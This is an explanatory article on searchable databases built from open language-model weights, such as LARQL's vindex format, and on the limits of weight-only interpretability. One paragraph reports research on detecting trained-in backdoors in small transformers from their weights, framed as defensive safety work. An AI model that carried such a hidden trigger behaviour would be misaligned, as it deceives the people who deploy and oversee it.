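# Feature databases built from open model weights, and the limits of weight-only analysis

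## What model weights contain and what running the model adds

A weight-derived feature database is a searchable index of the parameters of a trained neural network, usually a language model whose developer has released the weights. Each entry is a small piece of one weight matrix, and users look entries up by word or by similarity, mostly without running the model. These databases have appeared since 2026, and the best-known format is the "vindex" of the open-source tool LARQL. Their users draw conclusions about a model from its stored parameters without giving it any input, which is called weight-only analysis.

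A language model takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. A mid-sized open model has billions of them. An activation is a number or vector that the model computes during a forward pass, which is one run of the model on a particular input.

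### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in a form that much later work on weights has adopted. This section follows one of the paper's examples, the token "Barack".

The model first looks up "Barack" in the embedding matrix W_E, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector for "Barack" is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector kept at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and changes it only by adding a vector, which is called writing. The final stream is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions.

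At the end of the model, the output matrix W_U multiplies the final vector to give one score per vocabulary token, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities. If no layer added anything, the scores would come from the product W_U W_E, a fixed table with one number for every pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues observed that in real transformers this product often seems to help represent how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anyone can compute the table from the stored weights, so it is about the simplest weight-only result.

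Between the two ends lies a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and at the position of "Barack" one head adds

```
sum over positions j of   A_j · (W_O W_V x_j)
```

where x_j is the residual stream at position j and the A_j are non-negative shares that sum to 1. The product W_O W_V is fixed, and it determines what the head picks up from a position and what it adds at the destination. The shares A_j come from comparing the contents of the positions by way of two further matrices, so they exist only once there is a text. A database can store all the matrices of a head. It cannot store the shares.

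### The gated feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Older transformers used two matrices here. Noam Shazeer proposed versions with three in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and most open models now have this gated form:

```
FFN(x) = W_down( act(W_gate x) * (W_up x) )
```

The vector x is the residual stream after a rescaling step called normalisation, the asterisk multiplies entry by entry, and act is a fixed curve. The usual choice is Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. A layer that uses Swish is called SwiGLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) covers twelve open models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. All of them use SwiGLU except the Gemma models, which use a similar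 curve.

The layer splits exactly into its hidden units. Write gate_i and up_i for row i of W_gate and W_up, and down_i for column i of W_down. Then

```
FFN(x) = sum over i of   act(gate_i · x) · (up_i · x) · down_i
```

Each term of the sum is one neuron, with three vectors of the same dimension as the residual stream. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with each of the first two vectors and adds a multiple of the third to the stream.

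Suppose gate_i · x is 2, so that Swish gives about 1.76. If up_i · x is 3, the neuron adds 5.28 times its down column to the stream. If up_i · x is −3, it subtracts the same amount. The gate score (gate_i · x), which a database search typically ranks by, is 2 in both cases. Gerstner and Schütze point out that Swish also dips slightly below zero. At a gate score of −1 it returns about −0.27, so a weakly negative gate score reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution instead of reducing it to zero. They also note that flipping the signs of both the up row and the down column doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. The sign of a down column on its own is therefore arbitrary.

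Their own method uses only the weights. For every neuron, they computed the cosine similarity between its up row and its down column. In all twelve models, the median was positive in the earlier layers and negative in the last ones. They take this to mean that early neurons tend to strengthen directions already in the residual stream and late neurons tend to remove them.

### Singular value decomposition

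Neurons come ready-made with the architecture. Singular value decomposition (SVD) cuts a matrix up differently, into a sum of rank-one pieces:

```
M = U S V^T = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...
```

The vectors v_i have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and so are the u_i. The singular values s_i are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. To compute Mx, take the dot product of x with each v_i, multiply it by s_i, and add that much of u_i. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, who applied the method to attention heads in the image-and-text model CLIP, accordingly treat each piece as a direction to read from, a direction to write to and a strength. (They multiply vectors from the other side, so in their notation u and v change places.)

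A 2×2 case can be checked by hand:

```
[ 3  0 ]     [ 1.5  1.5 ]     [  1.5  -1.5 ]
[ 4  5 ]  =  [ 4.5  4.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

The first piece has singular value √45, about 6.71, with v_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and u_1 = (1, 3)/√10. The second has singular value √5, about 2.24, with v_2 = (1, −1)/√2 and u_2 = (3, −1)/√10. The squared singular values add up to 50, the same total as the squared entries of the matrix, and the first piece accounts for 45 of the 50.

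Suppose this is the gate matrix of a tiny layer with two neurons. A database of neurons would list the directions (3, 0) and (4, 5). A database of singular vectors would list (1, 1) and (1, −1), though their signs are arbitrary, and when singular values are equal, the directions themselves are not unique. Either list, with the rest of its decomposition, can be used to rebuild the matrix exactly, but the two lists have no direction in common. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which list better describes what the layer responds to.

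### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Both lists are supposed to capture features. The word has no settled meaning in this field, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, that satisfying formal definitions remain elusive. Here a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as "this text is in French" or "the last name mentioned was a politician's". A direction in a weight matrix may not match anything the model represents, and the model may represent a property that has no influence on its output. A database entry is therefore only a candidate feature until someone has checked that the model both represents and uses it.

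Superposition is the main reason to doubt that database entries and features correspond one to one. According to this hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features in two dimensions. The features then interfere with each other. When only the second feature is present, a dot product with the first feature's direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. Setting negative values to zero removes this error, which works as long as the features rarely occur together. Many neurons also have to share the residual stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written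 to the stream. An SVD of a weight matrix, however, can return no more read directions than the matrix has columns.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard attempt to undo superposition, and they work on activations. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a few active entries from a large dictionary:

```
a = act(W_enc x + b_enc)        x' = W_dec a + b_dec
```

Training minimises the squared error between x and x' plus a penalty on the summed size of the entries of a, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. However, the reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4, and the model then predicted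 text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose a search for "Paris" returns a neuron whose down column resembles the output vector for that token. Researchers can tell from the weights that a large positive activation of this neuron directly raises the score of "Paris", but to learn which texts produce such an activation, they run the model on a collection of texts and record the neuron's activations. Even if the neuron fires on every question about the capital of France, the answer may not depend on it, because other neurons may add the same direction. To test whether the answer depends on the neuron, researchers set its activation to zero, or swap in its value from a different input, and measure how the output changes.

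Analysing weights requires the model files and some matrix multiplication. Collecting activation data requires a corpus and many forward passes, often with a second language model to label the results. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that such labels depend strongly on both the labelling model and the quality of the dataset. The choice of corpus also affects what an SAE finds. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case where SAEs trained on general pretraining text usually had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. Interventions require the most computation, which grows in proportion to the number of objects tested, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. In a model with 30 layers of 10,000 neurons, switching off each neuron in turn takes 300,000 forward passes for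 a single prompt.

Weight-only analysis takes little compute and needs no corpus, but there is also a more principled case for it. Researchers at Apollo Research argue in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that studying activations in isolation tends to turn up structure in the data that the model never uses. In one of their examples, a layer of ten hidden units takes a number x and approximates x². The activations spread over ten dimensions, but the output depends on a single combination of them, which can be identified from the output weights but not from the activations. They write that the weights "contain the entire functional structure of the model, because they *are* the model".

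For safety work, the main attraction of analysing weights is coverage. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a secret trigger is in the input. Activation methods miss it unless the test inputs include the trigger, but the weights that implement it are always in the file. To test whether this makes backdoors detectable, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of small transformers with harmless defects, then gave it 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, a kind it had never seen. For backdoors that run through attention, it gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 93 percent of the time. Across a mixture of four attack types, it did so 81 percent of the time. At the setting that caught 94 percent of the attention-routed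 backdoors, it also flagged a fifth of the clean models. The targets had about 2,000 parameters each, millions of times fewer than the models people now index, so the result shows that detection from weights is possible in principle but provides little evidence that it would work in practice.

An earlier stage of the same project bears more directly on databases. Kabra and colleagues had their language model predict from a small transformer's weights what one feed-forward block would do to a given input. Its accuracy stuck at 45 percent, no better than a classifier that ignores the block's weights. When the language model did one matrix multiplication at a time, and ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps and the order of operations, it simulated whole toy transformers with 99 percent accuracy. The language model had the weights in both cases, so the difficulty was in combining the operations.

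In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares weights to a compiled program and activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. The weights are worth reading because, in this comparison, they are a finite and complete description of the network. But each weight only describes how earlier activations affect later ones, and a line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. A commenter on the Apollo post applies the same point to safety, arguing that someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it is safe if they do not know what A and B are.

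The weights, architecture and tokenizer together determine the model's output probabilities for every possible input. A database that keeps all the weights therefore loses no information from them, and one could still use it to run the model. But a lookup returns only a dot product with one row, a list of similar tokens or a singular value, without running the model. It leaves out the attention shares, the sign of the up row's dot product with a given input, the other neurons writing to the same stream and the mix of texts the model processes in use. Such lookups may not be enough to support a claim like "this neuron is how the model knows the capital of France".

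## How a weight-derived feature database is built and shared

LARQL, written by Chris Hay, converts the published weights of a transformer into a vindex, a directory of files arranged for searching. Users search it in LQL, a query language that resembles SQL. The most detailed description is the May 2026 version of the README in gburd's *LARQL*, a fork (a separately maintained copy) of Hay's code. Its main example is Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers, 10,240 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions.

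### From weight matrices to a search index

Extraction involves no training. LARQL copies the rows of every gate matrix into one file, gate_vectors.bin, which serves as the index. It copies the embedding matrix into a second file, embeddings.bin, which supplies a query vector for any word. For browsing, users need only the tokens that each column of a down matrix promotes, so LARQL stores a short list of tokens per neuron in a much smaller file, down_meta.bin. Divinci AI's *Gemma 4 e2b*, the documentation page (or "card") for a vindex of a later Google model, calls the method behind these lists vocabulary projection. The method multiplies a weight vector by the embedding or output matrix to find which tokens the vector most resembles or promotes.

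Every neuron becomes one entry, so Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, yields 348,160 entries. LARQL calls these entries features, although at this point they are only candidate features.

The file sizes follow from the same count. The index has 348,160 rows of 2,560 numbers, which take up 3.57 billion bytes at four bytes per number. This equals 3.3 GB in binary units (where 1 GB is 1,073,741,824 bytes) and matches the README's file list. The embeddings of some 262,000 tokens take up 2.5 GB by the same calculation, which also matches the list. At two bytes per number, the two files together take up about 3 GB, the README's figure for a vindex that supports only browsing. A vindex of that size can't also hold the up rows, down columns or attention matrices.

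LARQL can extract a model at three levels:

| Level | Contents | Listed size at two bytes per number | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browse | Gate rows, embeddings, top tokens of each neuron | about 3 GB | DESCRIBE, WALK, SELECT |
| Inference | Also the weights for a forward pass | about 6 GB | Also INFER |
| All | Also the output matrix and what LARQL needs to export a model | about 10 GB | Also COMPILE |

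The middle figure looks too low. At two bytes per number, the gate, up and down matrices take 1.78 GB each and the embeddings 1.34 GB, for a total of 6.7 GB without the attention weights. *Mechanistic interpretability*, a set of unofficial notes by programmerraja, lists the up matrices only at the largest level, but a gated feed-forward layer can't run without them. The README also names two different default levels, browse in its table and inference in its instructions. Parts of the README evidently date from an earlier version of the program. Anyone who downloads a vindex should therefore check which files are in it.

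The search ranks neurons by gate score. The two-neuron layer from the previous section has gate rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). A query of (1, 0) scores 3 against the first row and 4 against the second, so the second neuron ranks first, even though the first row points in the same direction as the query. LARQL's documentation uses the term "KNN", for k nearest neighbours, but the nearest neighbour by angle would be the first neuron. A neuron with a long gate row can rank high for many unrelated words.

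### DESCRIBE, WALK and INFER

DESCRIBE lists a word's associations. For "France" the README shows four, among them capital → Paris, from a neuron in layer 27, and language → French, from a neuron in layer 24. According to programmerraja, LARQL gets there as follows:

1. It splits "France" into tokens and looks up the embedding.
2. In each layer from 14 to 27, which it treats as the layers that hold knowledge, it multiplies the gate matrix by the embedding and keeps the ten neurons with the highest gate scores.
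3. For each of these neurons it reads the top token ("Paris") from down_meta.bin and the name of the relation ("capital"), if there is one, from a file of labels.
4. It merges the hits that share a target token and prints the result.

LARQL labels each result an edge, as in a graph that connects entities by named relations. The weights contain only a gate row that has a large dot product with one word's vector and a down column that promotes another word. None of the steps requires a forward pass, and the query is the same vector in layer 27 as in layer 14. In a running model, 27 earlier layers would have added to the residual stream before layer 27 read it.

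The scores are hard to interpret. In the README, the edge to Paris scores 1436.9 and the edge to French 35.2. In programmerraja's sample output for the same word, French scores higher, at 14.7 to 9.2 for Paris. Neither source explains the difference. gburd warns that DESCRIBE and WALK give noisy results on GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with four-bit weights, and recommends INFER instead. INFER uses the same four-bit weights, so presumably the rounding errors average out over thousands of neurons but not when a search relies on one neuron at a time.

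WALK takes a whole prompt and lists the top neurons in each layer, again without a forward pass or any attention step. According to programmerraja, it uses only the last token's embedding. If so, "The capital of France is", "The capital of Japan is" and "My name is" all return the same neurons, because they all end in "is". But the notes show a WALK result in which the France prompt leads to Paris, with gate scores of 105.7, 94.4 and 83.1 in three successive layers. The same three numbers appear in the README in an example of another command, where they measure something else, so the WALK result looks like an invented illustration.

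INFER runs the model, including attention, and returns probabilities for the next token. It needs at least the inference level. In the README's example, "Paris" has a probability of 97.91 percent. Hay's project compares LARQL's forward pass with two standard implementations by measuring how well each predicts the same text. In May 2026 the comparison exposed three errors in how LARQL loaded model settings. After the fixes, the results for four model families differed from the reference by less than 0.01 percent. This is good evidence that LARQL can still run a model correctly from the weights it has loaded. The README describes no comparable check on the output of DESCRIBE.

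TRACE, a companion to INFER, records what each layer adds during the run. For "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" ranks 50th after layer 22 and first after layer 24, where its probability is 0.714. The probability rises to 0.997 after layer 25. In layer 24, the feed-forward layer adds 24.4 to the score for "Paris", while attention, whose weights are not included in a browse-level vindex, adds 105.7. The neuron that DESCRIBE links most strongly to Paris is in layer 27, so on this prompt it can at most reinforce an answer the model has already reached.

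The README gives two times for searching one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 0.008 milliseconds in a table and 2.78 milliseconds in a benchmark further down. The first would require reading 52 million bytes of gate rows at more than 6 terabytes per second, which no laptop can do. The second agrees better with the 33 milliseconds listed for a DESCRIBE query, which covers 14 layers by default. On the same type of laptop, the graphics processor (GPU) needs only 11.4 milliseconds to run a four-bit version of the whole model for one more token. For a model of this size, searching the weights therefore doesn't save time over running it, but the user doesn't have to choose prompts or have a GPU.

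### Where the relation names come from

The word "Paris" in an edge comes from the neuron's down column, but a single neuron's three vectors contain no name for a relation such as "capital". LARQL keeps two files to supply relation names.

One of them, relation_clusters.json, holds 512 of what the README calls "discovered relation types" for Gemma 3 4B. Divinci AI's Gemma 4 vindex contains clusters of gate rows made with k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a number of groups the user sets beforehand. 512 is a power of two, which suggests that Hay also set the number of clusters in advance. If so, it isn't evidence of how many relations the model encodes.

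Clusters don't come with names, so Divinci AI used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to label them. Its card lists a 15 MB file of "Wikidata relation matching". The obvious way to match would be to find a Wikidata relation that connects the words on a neuron's input side to the words on its output side. But one pair of words isn't enough to identify the relation. France and Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", so we can't tell from that pair which of the two the neuron responds to, or whether it responds to either.

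The other file, feature_labels.json, holds "probe-confirmed" labels, and all four of the README's edges for France have the tag "probe". In interpretability research, a probe is usually a test on activations, such as a small classifier trained to detect a property in them. The README never describes its probe, but if the word has its usual meaning, someone probably confirmed the labels by running the model on many inputs. This fits the README's recipe for assembling a vindex, which fetches the labels for Gemma 3 4B from a separate repository instead of computing them from the weights. It also fits Divinci AI's description of its online viewer, which lets people search several vindexes by word, as showing "real probe-derived activations".

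So a DESCRIBE query needs no forward pass itself, but part of the answer may depend on forward passes that someone ran earlier. A strictly weight-only result leaves out the relation names with this tag and keeps only the gate scores and the projected tokens.

Even the projected tokens can be wrong. When Divinci AI built its Gemma 4 vindex, it had no access to the model's tokenizer, so it used the one from Qwen 2.5, a different model family. It describes the resulting labels as approximate, which seems too generous because each tokenizer numbers its tokens differently. Token 5,000 in Gemma's embedding matrix generally has nothing to do with token 5,000 in Qwen's list. Gemma also has 262,144 tokens and Qwen 2.5 only 151,643, so more than two fifths of Gemma's token numbers have no entry in Qwen's list. If the search uses the same substitute to convert a typed word into a token number, it also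 looks up the wrong embedding. In the card's main example, a neuron that ranks near the top for "Paris" has the Korean word for Seoul as its output token, and Divinci AI treats it as the neuron for Paris being a capital. With mismatched labels, there is no way to know the neuron's real output token.

### Singular vectors instead of neurons

The largest open models are hard to index neuron by neuron. Most are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 such layers. Each layer has 384 routed experts and uses six of them per token. Each expert has a gate matrix with 3,072 rows of 7,168 numbers. Together, the gate matrices contain 516 billion numbers, which would take about 2 terabytes at four bytes each.

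Divinci AI's *deepseek-v4-pro-vindex* (2026) is much smaller because it contains no neurons. Divinci AI computed the singular value decomposition of every expert's gate matrix and kept the 64 right singular vectors (the read directions v_i) with the largest singular values. The size again follows from the shape:

```
61 layers × 384 experts × 64 vectors × 7,168 numbers × 4 bytes = 42.98 GB
```

The match also shows that the file leaves out the one shared expert that each layer has in addition to its routed experts. A second file records where each layer begins, so a program can load one layer without reading the other 42 GB.

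Of the 3,072 directions in each gate matrix, the file keeps 64, or one in 48. It drops the singular values and the left singular vectors too. To see what that costs, write neuron j's gate score in terms of the decomposition:

```
gate_j · x = sum over i of   s_i · (u_i)_j · (v_i · x)
```

Only the last factor is available, and only for 64 values of i. A user can find out how well an input lines up with each of those directions, but not how strongly the expert responds to it or which neurons are involved. There isn't enough information to reconstruct the matrix even roughly, although Divinci AI writes on the card that reconstruction is "lossy". In the 2×2 example of the previous section, the file would keep only (1, 1)/√2, which is the strongest read direction of infinitely many matrices with very different neurons.

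Divinci AI reports a median var@64 of 0.065 for this model, meaning the 64 largest directions of a typical matrix account for 6.5 percent of the sum of its squared singular values. If the figure refers to the gate matrices, the file omits more than 90 percent of that sum for a typical one.

The card lists no embeddings, down columns or token labels, so the output side is missing. Divinci AI says on its organisation page that a search for "Paris → capital" in a vindex returns the layers, directions and token associations that encode the fact. The DeepSeek files can't support such a search on their own. A user would have to take the embedding of "Paris" from the original model, compare it with the stored directions, and then return to the original model to find out what the matching experts write to the stream.

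Divinci AI's *kimi-k2-instruct-vindex* (2026) is a file of the same kind for Kimi-K2-Instruct, a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters. It covers 60 layers and takes up 42.28 GB. In an earlier card for the same model, *Kimi-K2-Instruct Vindex*, Mooring (2026) uses the word vindex for a different object, a decomposition of the experts' down matrices rather than their gate matrices. The files listed there contain summary statistics of the singular values but no directions. Mooring nevertheless promises lookup of entity associations and editing of knowledge, which summary statistics cannot support. Mooring also announces routing statistics from running the model on 256 prompts, which would not be weight-only. When the card was published on 23 April 2026, Mooring declared a check of six layers complete, but the table of results had values for only three and marked the others as pending.

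The same name therefore covers objects that support quite different uses:

| Object | What one entry is | Output tokens | Enough to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARQL, browse level | A neuron's gate row | Yes | No |
| LARQL, all weights | A whole neuron | Yes | Yes |
| Divinci AI, Gemma 4 E2B | A gate row and a down column | Yes, but read with the wrong tokenizer | No, going by the listed files |
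| Divinci AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A read direction of one expert's gate matrix | No | No |
| Mooring, Kimi-K2 (April) | Statistics of one layer's down matrices | No | No |

A claim that "the vindex contains" some piece of knowledge means little until one knows which of these objects it refers to.

### Slices, checksums and patches

Most vindexes are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. LARQL's publishing command uploads six versions of a vindex, each to its own repository. These are the full version, a browse version and four slices for splitting a model between computers. For example, a laptop can hold the attention weights and the embeddings while a server holds the feed-forward layers. For a four-bit version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the laptop's share is 7.4 GB and the server's is 27 GB. The command also groups the repositories into collections for the model,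 the model family and the whole library.

One of these repositories is *gemma-3-4b-it-vindex-attn*, from Hay's own account, chrishayuk. Although its name includes "vindex", it is an attention-only slice, so it has no neurons and nothing for DESCRIBE to search. It also has no card, so a visitor who finds it through a search engine can learn from the collections which model it belongs to, but not how Hay made it or what it lacks.

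LARQL identifies files by their checksums, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. When someone publishes a new version, it compares the checksums of local and uploaded files and skips those that match, which can save an upload of 27 GB. A match only shows that a file hasn't changed since the last upload. The newer manifest format is more useful for checking where a vindex comes from, because it records the exact version of the source model and a checksum for each of the model's weight files. Another person can then download the same weights, repeat the extraction and compare the results.

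Such records would help with Divinci AI's Gemma 4 file. Its card describes the gate rows as correct Gemma 4 weights, but also lists a four-bit version of the model as the source. The rows are therefore rounded copies of Google's weights, stored in a higher-precision format. The rounding may make little difference when finding the top neurons for a word, but it could affect a statistic that depends on small differences between weights. Users couldn't tell from the stored number format that the weights had been rounded.

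Users share changes to a vindex as patches, which are small, separate text files that list insertions, deletions and updates. LARQL lays a patch over the vindex without altering the original files, so users can stack several patches and remove them later. According to the README, one inserted fact takes up about 10 KB, the size of one vector of 2,560 four-byte numbers. A developer can use a recipe file to combine a published vindex, other people's patches and a set of labels into a new vindex. The result depends on the work of several authors, and the original model's checksums no longer fully describe it.

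### Cards and licences

Divinci AI's cards are more careful than most in listing what the file is not. The DeepSeek and Kimi cards state that the file is not a runnable model, the raw weights, or a fine-tuned or compressed version of the model. Hugging Face still lists the DeepSeek file under "Finetuned" in its model family tree. The Gemma 4 card has a table of what the file is not, and warns that its inference endpoint produces incoherent text "by design" because the vindex is not a full transformer. This warning applies to Divinci AI's files and not to the format in general, since INFER is a complete forward pass in Hay's documentation.

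LARQL's code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Divinci AI puts its vindexes under CC-BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, and asks companies to contact it for other terms. Google, Meta, DeepSeek and the other model developers each released their weights under their own licences, and Divinci AI doesn't discuss in its cards how its terms fit with theirs. This question matters most for files of neurons, which are largely another developer's numbers in a new order. A company could run LARQL on Google's own release and get the same kind of gate rows without using Divinci AI's files. The singular vectors require a further computation, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat that too.

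The tools changed quickly in the first half of 2026. In April, Divinci AI needed seven bug fixes to build its Gemma 4 vindex, and it distributes the fixes in its own fork of *LARQL*. A month later, much of the README in gburd's fork covered serving models, for instance by spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over several machines without GPUs. On 22 May, *pg_infer 1.0.0 released* (Burd, 2026) announced an extension that makes vindexes available inside PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, so users can combine gate scores and labels with their other tables in ordinary SQL.

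The research meant to accompany the files has moved more slowly. In May, Divinci AI's organisation page listed eleven published vindexes, two more awaiting publication, and two papers with preprints to come. These entries had not changed by July. It is also hard to tell how many people use these databases, because Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for the repositories.

### Databases built from activations

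Open databases of model features existed before LARQL, and the best-known ones start from activations. Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each of a very large number of features, mostly dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders. One page has the explanation "references to labeling and classifications". It also lists the tokens that the feature promotes most, led by "labeled" (score 3.61) and "labelled" (3.13), and the tokens that it suppresses most. Both lists are vocabulary projections, like the token lists in a vindex.

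The page also gives an activation density of 0.013 percent, which means the feature was active on about one token in 7,700. Both this number and the usual kind of explanation come from activation data. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* describes how a person or a language model explains a feature by working out what the texts on which it is most active have in common. The post also covers a newer and cheaper method, in which Neuronpedia gives the feature's vector directly to a model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in words. Neuronpedia calls this "super unscientific", since a feature's vector is not an activation.

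A vindex contains no activation densities or example texts. The neuron behind the entry for capital → Paris may be active on one token in ten or one in ten million, and the output of DESCRIBE would look the same. However, a full LARQL extraction covers every feed-forward neuron in the model, while Neuronpedia can only show sparse-autoencoder features for models and layers on which someone has trained an autoencoder.

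## Reading neurons and attention heads by projecting their weights onto the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection turns a weight vector into a list of scores, one for each token. Zhang and colleagues trace it to the logit lens, a 2020 method for activations by the blogger nostalgebraist: multiply the residual stream after any layer by the output matrix, and see which next token the model favours so far. Databases apply the same multiplication to weights. For a single neuron, the reasoning behind an entry such as France → Paris goes as follows:

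1. The gate row has a large dot product with the embedding of "France".
2. Therefore the neuron becomes active when the model reads "France".
3. The down column has a large dot product with the output vector of "Paris".
4. Therefore the active neuron raises the score of "Paris".
5. Therefore the neuron stores a link from France to Paris.

Both dot products can be computed from the weights alone, but claims about what a neuron responds to and which token scores it raises are claims about the running model. The claim about raising scores is better supported. Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever a neuron writes in layer 20 is still a term in the final sum. The dot product of that term with a token's output vector gives the neuron's direct effect on the token's score, apart from the final normalisation. The dot product on the reading side is a less reliable guide to what the neuron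 responds to, because 20 earlier layers have already changed the stream it reads.

### A worked example

Take a residual stream with three dimensions. The embedding of "France" is (1, 0, 0), the output vector of "Paris" is (0, 0, 1), and a neuron has these weights:

```
gate = (3, 0, 0)     up = (1, -2, 0)     down = (0, 0, 2)
```

A search for "France" finds this neuron with a gate score of 3 and "Paris" as its top output token. The neuron's effect in the running model depends on the residual stream it receives. The values below use Swish and leave out normalisation.

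| Stream | Gate score | Up row's dot product | Change in the score of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | +5.7 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 3 | −3 | −17.1 |
| (0.1, −5, 0) | 0.3 | 10.1 | +3.5 |

The database entry describes only the top line, where the stream equals the embedding. If earlier layers have added half a unit in the second dimension, the neuron does nothing. If they have added two units, it pushes "Paris" down three times as hard as it pushes it up in the top line. The gate score is 3 in all three cases. In the bottom line, the stream hardly resembles "France", but a large dot product with the up row makes up for the low gate score. A search that ranks neurons by gate score would miss this case.

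### Key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) popularized the idea that feed-forward neurons store associations. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model of the older type, in which each neuron has one vector for reading and one for writing. They called these the key and the value, because the layer's output is a sum of values, each weighted by how well the input matches its key. Earlier researchers had noticed the resemblance to a memory, and Geva and colleagues set out to find what the memories contain.

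"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" interprets neurons' keys by running the model on text rather than by reading the weights. The researchers ran the model on every sentence of its training text, cut off after each word in turn. For 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the beginnings fit some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word. In higher layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as a shared subject of television shows.

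An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests that a single label is often not enough. For example, one neuron in layer 5 responded to texts that end in "press", including "It requires players to press" and "At post-game press". The students recorded two patterns for it, one for the word itself and one for news media.

Geva and colleagues projected the values onto the vocabulary and compared each value's top token with the word that came next in the text that most activated its neuron. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random token. This is strong evidence that some values predict what follows the pattern in their key, but more than 96 percent of neurons failed the test even in the best layers. The test is strict because it allows only one token and one text per neuron. Among the 100 values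 with the most confident top predictions, 46 had a top token that matched the next word in at least one of their neuron's 50 most activating texts, and 97 of the 100 were in layers 11 to 16. Geva and colleagues call the assumption that all layers share one embedding space naive and suggest that the lower layers may use a different one.

They also tested whether single neurons determine what a layer predicts. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token matched none of its neurons' top tokens. When there was a match, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60 percent of the time. In this model, a single neuron would therefore rarely produce a specific word such as "Paris" by itself.

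### Projecting the keys as well

Reading keys without any text came two years later. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, projected all the main weights of a transformer onto the vocabulary, mostly in GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million parameters. Their justification starts from an identity. Let E be the embedding matrix with one column per token, and let E' be a matrix that undoes it:

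```
x · k = (E^T x) · (E' k)        whenever E E' = I
```

The left side is the dot product that the neuron computes from the stream x and its key k. The right side writes the same number as a sum over tokens, so one can read E'k as the neuron's sensitivity to each token. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace E' with the transpose of E, so the identity no longer holds. They make this change because people read only the top 50 or 100 tokens, and the top entries of the exact version represent the whole vector poorly. With the transpose, the projection is the key's dot product with every token embedding, which is also what a database search computes.

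They then checked whether a neuron's key and value concern the same subject. About 5 percent of pairs shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. Two random lists of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would share 0.2 tokens on average, so this overlap isn't due to chance. But the paper's examples, with topics such as months and organs, come from this 5 percent, so they aren't typical neurons.

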